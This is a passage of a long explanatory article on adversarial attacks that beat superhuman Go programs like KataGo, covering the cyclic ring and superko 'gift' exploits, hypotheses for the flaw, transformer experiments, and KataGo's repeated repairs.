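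Pelrine won a much larger share of his games against Leela Zero than the adversary had, though most of his games were against a version that searched only a tenth as much. He understood what the trap required and could adapt it to the opponent's moves, while the adversary's search relied on predictions of KataGo's moves. He also plays Go far better than the adversary, which helped him hold the rest of the board. He won less often against Leela Zero than against the KGS bot, which may mean that Leela Zero is harder to trap, but a difference this size could easily arise by chance in so few games.

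### The news and the imitators

In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Tseng (2023) dates Pelrine's victory over KataGo to 2022. It became widely known in February 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported his 14 wins in 15 games. By 18 February, Go players were discussing the article on the forum where Wu described his earlier tests. The person who started the thread couldn't tell from the article whether the losing program was KataGo.

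Other outlets repeated the story. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* quotes Pelrine as saying that his method was "not completely trivial" but not "super-difficult" to learn. Both that article and Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* describe the trick as making a large loop around the program's stones while distracting it with moves in the corners. They leave out the inside group and the ring that the program builds around it. Surrounding a large group is an ordinary part of Go, and a reader who copied the attack from either article would probably lose.

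The strategy the program found was simple enough for a person to remember and apply on a board he had never seen before. A list of exact moves would have been useless as soon as the opponent played something else. For judging the weakness, this matters more than the fact that Pelrine would probably not have found the strategy by himself. PC Gamer also joked that people can beat the machine only by obeying another machine, but players have long used computers to prepare for opponents.

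It isn't clear how much skill the attack takes. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, tells readers they probably couldn't do it themselves. But one member of the Go forum pointed to a 5-kyu player, an ordinary club amateur about ten ranks below Pelrine, who had reported using the exploit successfully in December 2022. A single reported success doesn't show how often such a player would win. In April 2023 Nick Sibicky, a popular Go teacher, beat one of the strongest programs with the exploit in a YouTube video, according to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the community site MetaFilter.

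Wang and colleagues report that other people have reproduced the human attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai (a program derived from Leela Zero) and Tencent's FineArt. They don't give win rates, so it is unclear how reliably the attack works against each program. The evidence for Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, is weaker. They cite an online video in which Golaxy misjudged positions with rings, but they had not confirmed this themselves. Even if the video is accurate, a player would still have to get Golaxy into such a position during a game.

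Defending against the attack is easier to learn than carrying it out. Tseng and colleagues note that people who understand the attack can easily tell novices how to stop it.

### The adversary among human players

The adversary ranked about 17 kyu on KGS, 25 ranks below JBXKata005, the bot that Pelrine beat. Players usually count each rank as about one handicap stone. If ranks measured strength against every opponent, the adversary would need about 25 stones to have an even chance against a bot like this.

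The adversary played on KGS under the name "Adversary 0", and anyone could challenge it. Wang and colleagues report that these public games showed the same pattern again, with the adversary beating other people's bots with the cyclic attack but losing to novices. This is useful evidence because the researchers didn't choose the opponents. The adversary's rank of 17 kyu may overstate its strength against people if it earned some of that rank by beating strong bots.

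### Ke Jie's claim that foolish play wins

In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese professional and eight-time world champion who lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the strongest Go programs by playing dumb. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an article that a user uploaded to the Chinese news site ifeng, reports his remarks. According to Ke, researchers had set a very weak program against strong ones, and people then found they could copy it. They play chaotic moves, the strong program follows along passively, and it gradually loses, even after receiving nine stones. He said the method relies on a bug rather than real strength, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

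Much of this matches the history of the cyclic attack, including the weak program that people imitated and the nine-stone handicap. But his description leaves out the ring, and there is good evidence that chaotic play is not enough by itself. The programs that played random or nearly random moves hardly ever beat KataGo once it searched even four positions a move. Pelrine's moves looked foolish by ordinary standards, but each helped build or surround the ring.

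The article doesn't name the program Ke meant or include any games, and nobody seems to have published a test of his claim. The choice of program matters because KataGo's developers have trained it on ring positions since December 2022, although Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert can still beat repaired networks. His claim about AlphaGo is plausible, since its successors share the weakness, but DeepMind has never released AlphaGo, so outsiders can't test it.

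There also seem to be no published games from 2025 or 2026 in which a person beat a leading program with the cyclic attack. Shin Jin-seo didn't use it in his match of July 2026. According to NOWnews' *圍棋「最強AI」為何輸了？*, he told reporters that he had given up his usual style to avoid fights and win on territory alone, and that playing this way was painful. If a trick worked reliably against the current KataGo, one might expect a player who had prepared for months to use it, or at least not to need two stones. But he may not have wanted to win a public match with a trick.

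Pelrine's wins came more than three years before Shin's, but *신공지능*, a column in the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, claims that nobody beat a Go program between Lee Sedol in 2016 and Shin. The column also says that few professionals could hold out against KataGo in practice games, even with a three-stone handicap. Pelrine, an amateur, beat a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

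## Finding out why the programs misjudge circular groups

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share three features that might explain why they all overrate large rings. They use convolutional networks, they learned Go by playing against themselves, and they rely on deep neural networks, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. Each explanation implies a different set of other programs that should have the flaw.

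### Counting around a ring

In *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on a Go forum, David Wu proposed a specific error that might explain the misjudgments. In networks like KataGo's, information travels only one point per convolutional layer. To judge a long group, the network has to add up liberties that may be twenty points apart, which it can only do by passing running totals from stone to stone.

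Suppose five stones stand in a row:

A – B – C – D – E

A, C and E each have one liberty, and enemy stones block everything else. At each layer, a stone's left total becomes its left neighbour's left total plus that neighbour's own liberties, and its right total is updated the same way from the right. After a few layers, C has a left total of 1 and a right total of 1. Adding C's own liberty gives the correct count of 3. Nothing lies beyond A or E, so further layers don't change it.

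Now suppose a chain of 20 stones forms a closed ring with three liberties. After 20 layers, the clockwise and anticlockwise totals arriving at a stone have each gone all the way round and include all three liberties. If the stone has no liberty of its own, its count is 6. The ring has no end where the totals would stop, so after 40 layers the count is 12.

If this ring is in a race with an enemy group that has five liberties, it loses no matter who moves first. A network that counts six liberties for the ring will predict that it wins. The same error with eyes is worse, because counting one real eye from both sides gives two, and the network would then rate the group as safe and not defend it.

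These numbers are invented, and Wu calls his description an oversimplification. He has also explained the idea in programmers' terms. One way to count a group's liberties is to collect the different empty points next to it. Another is to walk along the stones, adding as one goes, without recording where one has been. The second method needs less memory, and the two agree on every group that doesn't loop back on itself. Programmers make this mistake too, when they write code that works on branching structures but fails on loops.

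The programs have no trouble with small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape and it appears in practically every game.

Wu's evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the group inside surrounded, KataGo no longer misjudged the position. It didn't seem to matter whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside. One sceptic doubted that miscounting fully explained the error, because KataGo solves other life-and-death problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu answered that this supports his explanation, since KataGo solves them when there is no large ring and fails when there is one.

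The edits are good evidence that the closed ring triggers the error, but weaker evidence about the calculation behind it, because any rule that ignored loops would fail on the same positions. Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation but said he might have the details wrong.

### Why training leaves the error in place

A program keeps a wrong rule if training seldom penalizes it. Wu estimates that the simple count works for more than 99.9% of the data in natural games. Even when a large ring appears, the group often lives anyway. The opponent can normally force a player to fill in a false eye, but in a ring such an eye may be as good as a real one, because the stones on either side of it are also connected the other way around the ring.

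He estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Among professionals, a notable case occurs only every few years and is usually news. At that rate, KataGo's 57 million training games would have included at most about 57,000 with such a ring. The network would have had examples to learn from, but they were a tiny part of its training data, and a rule that handles loops is harder to learn.

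Self-play may make this misjudgment worse. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration, so that training settles into a local equilibrium. This might happen with rings because both players use the same network and so both overrate the ring. The player who could capture it expects the attack to fail and plays elsewhere. The ring survives, its owner wins, and the result reinforces the network's estimate that the ring was safe. Self-play provides no opponent who judges rings correctly and would break this pattern.

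The broadest explanation is that deep networks learn whatever fits their training data, which doesn't ensure that they get unfamiliar cases right. The repaired versions of KataGo give this some support, since they trained on many rings and still lost to rings with a slightly different group inside. But the explanation is hard to test because it would fit almost any exploit equally well, and it doesn't show why the programs fail on rings in particular.

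The explanations can be compared by what each would lead one to expect of programs unlike KataGo:

| Explanation | A network that isn't convolutional | A network that learned only from human games | A network that has trained on rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local counting rule | No particular reason to fail | Should fail, since rings are rare there too | Should improve if it learns a rule that handles loops |
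| Blind spot of self-play | Should fail if it trains by self-play | Might do better, since people do capture weak rings | Should improve |
| Poor generalisation | Should fail | Should fail | Should improve mainly on rings like those it has seen |

The two explanations are compatible, and Wu attributes the flaw to the combination of the counting rule and the shortage of examples.

### Two positions that differ by one stone

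Wang and colleagues looked for where in the network rings make a difference. They took positions containing a closed ring and changed each one as little as possible to break the ring. In the pair they illustrate, the two positions differ by a single stone. They ran the 2022 network on both versions and compared its *activations*, the numbers that each channel holds for each point of the board after each layer.

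At layer 25, the activations for the two positions were fairly similar. At layer 26 they differed strongly, mainly in a few channels. The researchers then kept the ring position fixed and compared the 2022 network with checkpoint 580, a later version that had trained on rings. Again, the activations differed little at layer 25 and strongly in a few channels at layer 26. Training on rings had changed the network's response to a ring in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

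This is a useful lead, and Wang and colleagues present it as one, but it doesn't explain how the error arises, because it locates a difference without identifying what the channels compute. The network might use them to compute whether the group is safe, or they might only carry a result computed elsewhere, since breaking the ring changes the network's evaluation and everything that depends on it. One way to tell would be to overwrite the values in those channels while the network evaluates a ring, and check whether its estimate of the game becomes correct.

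The result also does not specifically support Wu's counting rule. In the simplest version of that rule, the totals for a closed and a broken ring should diverge gradually over many layers, so an abrupt split at one layer is unexpected. However, layer 26 may be where the network first turns its totals into a judgement. A convincing account would identify the channels that hold the liberty count and show the count growing as it goes round the ring.

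### A Go program built on a transformer

Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by training a Go program that uses a *vision transformer* instead. This design from image recognition divides its input into patches. In every layer, each patch can take in information from all the others, with weights that depend on the patches' contents. A stone in one corner can therefore influence the far corner within a single layer, so the network doesn't have to pass totals along a chain.

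The network keeps KataGo's inputs and output layers and replaces only the part in between. It pads the board to 20 by 20 points and divides it into 100 patches of two by two. The final version has 16 layers and about 29 million parameters.

The program learned entirely from self-play. The researchers started with a 4-layer network, then moved to 8 layers and 16, training each larger network on its predecessors' games before it began to play its own. Training took 563 V100 GPU-days, about a fortieth of their estimate for the 2022 network. They had no access to the special starting positions that Wu uses to train KataGo.

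The transformer is a less efficient Go player than a convolutional network. A 10-block convolutional network, which the researchers trained for comparison, took 121 GPU-days to become about as strong as the 8-layer transformer, with a fifth as many parameters. But with enough search, the 16-layer transformer reached the level of the best humans. Tseng and colleagues put it at 3,863 Elo points at 32,768 visits, 14 points below the highest human rating they found, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. (*Vision transformer*, the project's page on the program, gives 3,877 for the lower setting, which in the paper is the human record.)

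Games against people support the estimate. At 65,536 visits, the program played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server and reached ninth place, ahead of several KataGo bots. It beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang by 12 points. It then lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, after misplaying the "flying dagger" opening. Li agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch, which the program won by four points.

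The loss to Li is also evidence about the cause of the ring problem. The transformer had trained without the flying dagger positions that Wu gave KataGo, and it developed a weakness in them, as earlier convolutional programs had. Rare and difficult positions can evidently produce the same weakness in networks of quite different designs.

### The attack on the transformer

The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, close to its win rate against ELF OpenGo. The project's page shows four wins, by 86.5 to 130.5 points, and four losses, by 261.5 to 337.5 points.

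The researchers then trained the adversary further against the transformer for 409 GPU-days. They began with an opponent that didn't search, then repeatedly doubled its visits up to 2,048. After this training, the adversary won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times the maximum used in training.

The adversary's games against the transformer look different from those against KataGo. It builds small groups inside the ring, and the board fills up until little open space remains. In one game on the project's page, the adversary claimed the centre at move 17 and had finished its inside group by move 49. The transformer completed the ring around that group at move 248 and captured the group at move 255. That capture would normally have ended the danger, but the adversary played back into the space and set up a new group there. By move 283 the ring could not be saved,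 and the adversary captured it at move 335.

Kellin Pelrine beat the transformer by hand too. Playing White against the program at 65,536 visits, he set up a loosely surrounded square group by move 56. He then built his wall with plenty of liberties, so that the program would have to detect the danger early to save itself. After move 208 it was too late, and the program resigned at move 244.

The new adversary also did very well against the convolutional network that the researchers had trained for comparison, so the fault it exploited wasn't specific to transformers.

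Tseng and colleagues also tested versions of both networks saved during training. Both became vulnerable early on, and the stronger versions lost more often to the original adversary than the weaker ones. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer, which may mean that transformers resist the attack slightly better at equal strength.

Whenever the researchers switched to a larger transformer with random weights, the adversary's win rate dropped, then quickly rose again while the new network was still learning from its predecessors' games. The network learned the weakness from those games before it had played any of its own, as one would expect if the error comes from what the games contain or leave out.

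### What the transformer rules out

The test shows that a program can have the flaw without using a convolutional neural network (CNN). In that sense, the project's page is right that the test "rules out CNN backbones as the root cause". But convolution could still contribute to the flaw in KataGo, since two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons. A transformer can process the whole ring at once, but if adding up liberties piece by piece works in nearly every game, training will do little to steer it towards another method.

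Wu had said before the experiment that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, so the result doesn't refute him. But it weakens the part of his explanation about how convolutional networks pass information and strengthens the part about the shortage of examples.

One objection is that 16 layers may be too few to analyse a ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this on smaller boards, where rings are shorter and a shallow network should cope better. If depth were the problem, the transformer should at least have done better than convolutional networks there. But its adversary still beat it on 13×13 boards when the transformer searched 512 positions a move, while the original adversary had beaten the 2022 network on boards as small as 12×12. With the same amount of search, the transformer also misjudged a ring that the researchers built by hand on an 11×11 board.

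This makes it unlikely that a few more layers would help. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem. Their network could probably have become stronger, because another network of the same size, trained on games by KataGo's stronger networks, was about 277 Elo points stronger. The test also changed only the network's design. The transformer still learned from self-play, with KataGo's inputs and the same kind of search, so we can't tell from its failure whether the fault lies in self-play or in deep learning generally.

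### Wider views and mixed networks

Two further experiments kept convolution but changed how much of the board a network can draw on. In one, members of the same research team trained convolutional networks with larger *kernels*, so that each layer uses a wider area around each point. The networks misjudged rings as badly as before. The team didn't consider this conclusive, because a network with larger kernels may still favour local rules, and these networks had learned from KataGo's old self-play games, which contained few useful examples of rings.

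The other experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu (a different Wu, at Academia Sinica in Taiwan) and colleagues combined the two designs in a network called ResTNet, which has seven convolutional blocks with three transformer blocks placed between them. They compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks, and trained both on a million games by strong players on the Tygem server.

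The test used 24 published games in which the original cyclic adversary had played KataGo. Each network was given an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end, from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and the test measured the average squared error on the rings. The error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. A network that always answered 0, meaning "don't know", would have an error of 1. The convolutional network was therefore confidently wrong about most rings, while the hybrid did about as well on average as always answering 0. The hybrid's average may include both rings it judged correctly and rings it got badly wrong.

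The networks then played against the adversary from positions in these games where a ring was already on the board, 30 times for each of the 24 games. The adversary beat the convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the hybrid 23.91% of the time. The hybrid was also better at *ladders*, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and a single distant stone can decide whether the group escapes. It predicted the outcome correctly in 80% of cases, compared with 59% for the convolutional network. So the transformer blocks seem to help with long-range patterns in general.

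This doesn't conflict with the failure of the pure transformer. Ju and colleagues tested the hybrid only against an unchanged adversary, which had trained against KataGo and still predicted KataGo's replies. The pure transformer had also won nearly all its games against that adversary, and it began to lose heavily only when the researchers trained a new adversary against it. The hybrid hasn't been tested this way. The hybrid is also a stronger player than the convolutional network, which may account for part of the difference. It won 60.9% of its games against a set of early KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network.

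The convolutional network's 70% may be the more interesting result for explaining the flaw. Both networks had learned from games between people, who can see that a ring is in danger and capture it, rather than from self-play, yet the convolutional one still misjudged most of the rings. If self-play were the whole trouble, it should have done better. Its failure fits better with the idea that networks learn a rule that ignores loops whenever loops are rare in their data, whoever played the games. The evidence is limited because KataGo had already gone wrong in these games, and a network of modest strength might lose some of the positions through ordinary mistakes. But such mistakes wouldn't explain why its predictions for the rings themselves were so far off.

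## Repairing KataGo with hand-made training positions

If KataGo misjudges rings mainly because its training games contain so few of them, the obvious remedy is to add more. David Wu began doing this in December 2022, the month the researchers disclosed the cyclic exploit. He changed only the starting positions of some self-play games.

### How the repair works

Since then, KataGo has begun some of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack is already under way. The share was 0.08% at first and rose to a few tenths of a percent as the collection of positions grew. KataGo's developers wrote the first positions by hand, modelling them on the original adversary's strategy, and the researchers gave Wu records of the adversary's games. According to *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a summary for general readers, the developers also added ring positions that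 Go players had found online.

From such a position, KataGo plays both sides as usual and learns from the result. In ordinary self-play, misjudging a ring does not lead to a loss, but if the game starts with the ring surrounded and close to capture, the search has a good chance of finding the capture by itself. The ring's owner then loses, and training moves the value head's estimate towards that result. Once the value head recognises a ring that is three moves from capture, a search that starts six moves away can detect the danger without reaching the capture, so the correction should spread back to earlier positions.

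Wu kept the share of ring positions small to protect KataGo's ordinary play, since every game that starts from a ring replaces an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues describe the training as mild, meant to improve KataGo's understanding of rings while preserving its strength in normal games. Wu also wasn't sure the repair would work. In an *Ars Technica* article about Go, he called it a "very early experiment" to see whether adding a tiny percentage of ring positions would force the network to learn them.

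Wu estimated that fewer than 0.1% of natural games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for other reasons, so even this small share of new games nearly doubled the supply, at the very least. Someone in the same thread suggested also training KataGo on toroidal Go, a variant in which the board wraps around at the edges and rings are more common. This would supply many kinds of ring without anyone having to design them, but the network would also learn patterns that don't apply on an ordinary board.

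### The first round

The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, though it took several hundred million training steps to drop dramatically. By May 2023 it won none of its 50 games against the newest 60-block network searching 32 positions a move. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that even without search the network won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%), whereas the 2022 network had lost every game at that setting. Wu claimed only partial success in a 2023 Reddit post, cited by Tseng and colleagues, titled "KataGo should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now".

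Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary, this time against repaired networks. After another 1,154.9 GPU-days, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. The 17.5% figure is imprecise, since the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 33%. The 47% figure is more informative, because an opponent playing good Go would have to be almost as strong as KataGo to match it.

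The adversary still captured rings, but it now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. KataGo had evidently learned to recognise the rings it had seen in training better than rings in general.

The repair made KataGo harder to attack. The original adversary started from random weights and won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits after 1,206 GPU-days of training. Its successor started from an adversary that could already build rings, yet won only 47% after a similar amount of extra training. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with much more training on rings, KataGo could require too much compute to exploit.

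The defence had also taken very little compute. Tseng and colleagues estimate that all of KataGo's training between December 2022 and May 2023 took about 2,800 GPU-days. If the ring games took as much compute per game as the others, their 0.08% share comes to a little over two GPU-days. The attacker's extra training took several hundred times as much. But this comparison leaves out the work of finding the positions. KataGo's developers knew which rings to train on because an attacker and many human players had already found them.

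### The December 2023 network

By the end of 2023, KataGo's strongest network had an 18-block design that plays better than the older 40-block and 60-block networks with the same amount of computation. It had also trained on positions with circular groups for a year. Tseng and colleagues attacked this network in two ways.

For the first attack, the researchers continued training the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. KataGo's official training was still running, so they kept replacing the opponent with a newer network from August to December 2023. After 1,098 more GPU-days, the adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

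This adversary varied the shape inside the ring less than the original did, and nearly always built what the researchers call a "double cut". They suspect that the repair had left fewer kinds of ring that worked, so the adversary had to use a narrow version to win consistently. *Positional adversarial training*, the project's page on these attacks, describes a game against the network at 65,536 visits. KataGo had loosely enclosed the adversary's inside group by move 98, and the double cut was complete at move 122. KataGo could still have escaped at move 210 but didn't, and the adversary captured the ring at move 217 and won by 128.5 points.

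The second attack started from a snapshot of the original adversary taken before it had learned to build rings, in the hope that it would find a different way to win. After 1,697 GPU-days of further training, it won 91% of its games against the same network at 512 visits without using rings.

### The gift attack

The new adversary wins by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. The trick depends on the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position. Go players call the underlying shape "sending two, returning one".

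In this example, A, B and C are neighbouring points in a row. The adversary's stones surround A and B, while KataGo's stones surround C on its other sides. KataGo has a stone on B, and A and C are empty. The adversary's group has one eye elsewhere and needs a second to live. It is currently dead, because if the adversary plays A, KataGo connects at C and prevents the second eye.

1. KataGo plays A, for no good reason. Its stones on A and B now share a single liberty, C.
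2. The adversary plays C and captures both stones, leaving A and B empty.
3. The adversary's stone on C now has only one liberty, B. KataGo would like to play there and capture it. But this would leave a KataGo stone on B with A and C empty, exactly the position before step 1, so superko forbids it.
4. KataGo has to play somewhere else, and the adversary plays B. The empty point A is now a second eye, and the group is alive.

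Without the superko rule, KataGo would recapture in step 3 and the group would be dead again, so the gift would do no harm. The gift would also do no harm under situational superko, which forbids repeating a position only with the same player to move, because KataGo was to move in the original position and the adversary would be to move after the recapture. The studies used positional superko.

In step 3, KataGo can escape only by first making a threat elsewhere that the adversary has to answer. The two extra stones make the board differ from the earlier position, so KataGo may then recapture. An attacker therefore has to leave KataGo few weaknesses to threaten.

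In the game that *Positional adversarial training* describes, KataGo searched 512 positions a move and estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. The adversary later pushed some stones into KataGo's territory, where good play would have captured them. At move 206 KataGo offered two stones for the first time. This was harmless, and KataGo did it several more times in two parts of the board. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top, so another offer of two stones there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo made that offer at move 344. The adversary captured the two stones, the superko rule barred KataGo from recapturing, and two moves later the group had a second eye. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

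The margins are usually smaller than in the ring games. The adversary won nine of ten randomly chosen games at 512 visits, by 10.5 to 105.5 points, and lost the other by 61.5.

Tseng and colleagues found the mistake strange because KataGo trains with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. Wu offered an explanation in the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*. He estimated that the version of the superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and said that shapes like this one come up fairly often in real games, where a different order of moves makes them harmless. When he changed the superko rule, the network's raw outputs for the adversary's positions stayed the same. His best guess is that the network has learned to treat the shape as safe and misses the rare case in which the rule matters.

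His check is evidence for this, at least as a description of the error, because a network that took the rule into account would have given different answers. It also suggests that giving a network a fact about the game as an input helps little if training almost never rewards using it.

One commenter in the same discussion had suspected that the attack pushed the disaster too far ahead for the network to detect. Wu disagreed, because the network misses something only two or three moves away. Search therefore corrects this mistake more easily than the misjudgement of rings, and the adversary's win rate falls much faster with added search than it does for the ring attack. The adversary still wins 91% of games when KataGo uses 512 visits, well above the superhuman threshold of 64, so the attack also works against KataGo at superhuman strength.

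The gift adversary did much worse against KataGo's earlier 18-block networks. But Wu found that older networks also misjudge the adversary's positions, so the weakness was not new. The adversary had probably just specialised in steering the December 2023 network into those positions.

### Another repair and another ring

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training, and this time the effect was much quicker. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

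Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, starting from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. They trained it against the May 2024 network for 293 GPU-days, increasing the victim's search from 16 to 1,024 visits. The new attacker won 75% of its games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped, because training against deeper search was taking more and more compute.

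| Network attacked | Method | Extra training (GPU-days) | Adversary's win rate | With deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | ring at the side of the board | 1,155 | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | ring around a double cut | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| December 2023 | gift | 1,697 | 91% at 512 visits | falls quickly |
| May 2024 | large, oblong ring | 293 | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 |

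The attackers in the table had different starting points, so the third column isn't a fair measure of how hard each network was to beat. Including the earlier runs it built on, the last attack took 3,671 GPU-days, or 9% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

Later ring attacks needed less training, but that doesn't prove KataGo was getting easier to beat. The last adversary also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary that had trained against that network for almost four times as long. The researchers attribute the earlier adversary's slower progress to its long series of opponents and to bad luck, because it had settled on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve.

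The last adversary's strategy was to make the ring bigger. In one game at 65,536 visits, it first staked out a wide area open towards the centre and only started to surround KataGo's stones in earnest around move 129. It connected its own stones so that the surrounding groups had plenty of liberties, which probably forced KataGo to search further ahead to find the threat. KataGo's move 198 completed the ring and lost the game. The adversary captured the ring at move 233 and won by 120.5 points.

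Wu thinks new rings keep working because there are so many kinds. A ring can be large or small, and it can have a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be racing against the group inside it or one outside, with any number of liberties on each side, and there may be kos or a ring inside the ring. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but KataGo sees huge numbers of them in self-play. What it learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings, so it has many separate blind spots. An attacker finds one or two of these, more or less by chance, and once it is winning, its training gives it no incentive to find the others.

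This fits the results well. A few tenths of a percent of training games was enough to stop each attack that KataGo's developers knew about, so the main limit seems to have been which rings were in the collection rather than its small share of training. A larger share of the same positions would probably have made KataGo more reliable on those rings without covering the next one. The repairs still helped. None of the later attackers matched the original adversary's win rates of 97% at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million, though the last one might have come closer with more training.

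### Beating the repaired networks by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten the unrepaired programs, learned all three of the newer attacks and used each to beat the December 2023 network. *Positional adversarial training* includes his games and some of his failed attempts.

| Attack | KataGo's visits | Date of the win | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 (no search) | March 2024 | some for lack of points; several at 256 and 512 visits |
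| Ring around a double cut | 512 | May 2024 | more than 20 |
| Large ring | 4,096 | July 2024 | 2 |

The gift attack was the hardest to use against a program that searches. Pelrine easily set up the shapes and kept the rest of the board under control, but at 256 and 512 visits KataGo didn't offer the stones. The researchers think the attacker also has to balance the value of moves across the whole board, so that KataGo finds no move much better than the gift but doesn't search that area enough to find the consequences. An adversary can learn this balance over millions of training steps, but a person would find it difficult to judge. Even without search, KataGo made a gift in two of the three places Pelrine had prepared. This saved two groups that should have died, and KataGo resigned.

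The double-cut attack needed a distraction. In his failed attempts, Pelrine built and surrounded the ring, but KataGo defended in time. In the game he won, he timed a threat against a string of stones attached to the ring to coincide with KataGo's last chance to save the ring. KataGo let him capture the string, and would still have been well ahead if it had then captured part of the group inside the ring. Instead it played elsewhere, and Pelrine filled the liberty he needed to win the race. The researchers conclude that the decisive threat has to look like a natural move unrelated to the ring.

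The large-ring attack was much easier. Pelrine won on his third try, against a version of KataGo that searched eight times as many positions. He aimed for a big ring, plenty of liberties for his surrounding groups, and an eye in KataGo's ring, because such an eye had helped some earlier attacks. At move 142 KataGo made an eye in the ring although it had more valuable moves elsewhere, apparently in response to the threat. It could still have saved the ring by forcing a seki at move 232, but it did not, and Pelrine captured the ring at move 253.

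He won three games and failed more than 22 times, whereas he had won 14 of 15 games against the KGS bot. The three wins show that a person can still beat a repaired KataGo at a superhuman setting, but not that he can do it reliably. He could also study the adversaries' games against the same network beforehand, which most opponents can't do. He played only the December 2023 network, to compare the difficulty of the attacks, so no human win over the May 2024 network using these attacks has been published.

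### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network was the last and strongest 18-block network available when Tseng and colleagues did their tests. The first network of a larger, 28-block design had already appeared on 2 May 2024, according to the update log on KataGo's training website. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack it because they would first have had to merge a new version of KataGo into the modified copy that ran their adversary's search.

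The log shows several changes since then. Version 1.16.0, released in April 2025, began recording additional training data for experiments with the search. In March 2026 the contributor hzy, supported by the company ZhiziGo, released a 28-block network trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The website lists it as the strongest network with a reliable rating. On 8 April the website added a larger 40-block network from hzy and ZhiziGo and began using it to generate self-play games.

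KataGo has also adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells computer analysis of Go games, reports that KataGo had released a transformer-based design a week earlier and that it gives much stronger analysis at about the same speed. The announcement, which dates from no later than early August 2026, also promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights". That would help in fights over circular groups, but AI Sensei has a commercial interest in the claim and gives no tests to support it. KataGo had reached version 1.18.1 by the end of August, according to the release list shown with its *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*.

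None of these announcements mentions rings, gifts or adversaries. The new networks were probably trained on some ring positions, since hzy trained the March network on public data from the same self-play run to which Wu had been adding such positions since 2022. But KataGo's developers don't seem to have published what share of the training data these positions now make up, which ones they have added since February 2024, or how often the newer networks misjudge a ring. It is also unclear what the additional data used for the April network contained.

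The higher ratings don't help to answer the question, since the 2022 network also had an excellent rating. KataGo's website calculates the ratings from about two million games between KataGo's own networks, and warns that this may slightly inflate them. Two networks that both misjudge rings will seldom exploit that weakness in each other.

The newer networks may do better because they are stronger and have had at least some further training on rings, and larger networks may more easily learn an exact rule for counting liberties. But Tseng and colleagues had already shown that a Go program built on a transformer can have the weakness, and when they attacked repaired versions of KataGo, they found a new ring that worked every time.

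Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against any KataGo network released after May 2024, so it is unknown how well the current networks would resist a new one. The old adversaries would probably lose to them, but they also lost to the May 2024 network, which a new adversary then beat after less than 300 GPU-days of training. Repeating that experiment would take more computation now because the larger networks take longer to evaluate each position, and the researchers would have to adapt their software to the new network designs.

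## Repairing KataGo with repeated rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repairs taught KataGo to handle the rings in his collection, but new attackers found others. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the search for the missing rings. They trained the 2022 network to beat the original cyclic adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved network, and repeated the cycle for nine rounds. They hoped the attackers would eventually run out of rings that worked, but the last adversary still won 42% of its games against a network searching 65,536 positions a move.

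### How a round works

In the defence stage, the network plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, to learn to withstand the attack, and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary strength. In the attack stage, the network is frozen and the adversary resumes training against it.

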